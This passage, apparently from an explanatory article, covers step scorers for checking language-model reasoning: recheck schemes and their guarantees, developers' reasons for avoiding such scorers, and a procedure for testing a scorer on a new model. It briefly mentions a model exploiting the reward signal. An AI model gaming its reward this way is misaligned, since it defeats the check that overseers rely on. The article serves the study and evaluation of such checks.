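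The system also sends a random share of the confident cases to the stronger check. Otherwise, it would never detect the mistakes of a scorer that confidently accepted everything. The system solved 43.1% of Sudoku puzzles with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% and 5.32 checks when every step got one. The reduction in checks was smaller on MATH's hardest level, where the scorer's results were less decisive. There, the system reached 60% accuracy with two checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

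The method has a guarantee that requires no assumption about the scorer or the writer, but small samples make it weak. With N wrong solutions, a share q of confident cases rechecked, a step size η for adjusting the cut-offs and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, the false-acceptance rate can exceed its target by up to

$$\frac{1+2\eta/q}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}}+\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq}$$

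For 1,000 wrong solutions, with a 10% recheck rate and η and δ both set to 0.05, this is about 35 percentage points. In the experiments, the error rates settled much closer to their targets. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so false acceptances could be concentrated on the hardest problems. And it doesn't help without a reliable strong check.

### What developers use

DeepSeek's 2025 technical report on R1 gives one developer's reasons for training without step scorers. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, the scorers brought no significant gain on complex reasoning. The difficulties include defining a step, paying for labels and preventing the model from exploiting the reward.

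More recently, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ways to train reasoning models with less human input. It describes automatic checks of answers and programs as the most direct source of feedback at scale. Learned reward models and language-model judges can provide feedback on tasks without such checks, but their scores are only proxies for what people want. Neither account shows how widely developers of frontier models use step scorers today.

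### A check before using a scorer on a new model

Anyone who wants to use a step scorer on a new model can test it first on problems that people can still check:

1. Collect the new model's solutions to problems of varied difficulty, and have at least two people label the steps independently.
2. Choose a cut-off on the easier half. Then measure false acceptances and false alarms separately on the harder half, for single steps and for whole solutions.
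3. Cut the same solutions into steps in a different way, reword them without changing the mathematics, and count how many verdicts change.
4. Have the scorer choose among several solutions per problem, and compare its choices with random selection and a majority vote.
5. Repeat the measurements on solutions by one of the scorer's training generators.

Choosing the cut-off on easier problems and testing it on harder ones is a small-scale test of whether a scorer trained on weaker models can supervise stronger ones. If the error rates rise sharply from the easier half to the harder half, there is little reason to trust the scorer on problems that are harder still. Comparing these results with those on the training generator shows whether the scorer is worse on the new model or was never good enough.

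The fewer wrong solutions the sample contains, the less the check can detect. With 100 wrong solutions, a measured catch rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. If only one solution in ten is wrong, a random sample would need about 1,000 solutions to include that many. Labeling them would take 1,500 hours at the *Hard2Verify* annotators' rate of 90 minutes per solution. Sampling equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench, greatly reduces this work. The results for the two groups then need to be weighted by how often the model produces each, or the error rates will describe a mix of solutions that the model doesn't produce.

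Comparing a scorer with random guessing is useful for steps as well as for whole solutions. A scorer that flags steps at random flags wrong and right steps at the same rate, so catching 30% of wrong steps is no better than chance if the scorer also flags 30% of right ones.

Checking the scorer once isn't enough if the generating model learns from the scorer's verdicts. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses this case mathematically, using generators whose output depends on a verifier's earlier decisions, including its mistakes. It proves that a verifier trained only on transcripts produced under a perfect verifier can need far more examples than one trained through interaction. In practice, someone would have to keep labelling new samples as the model's writing changes.
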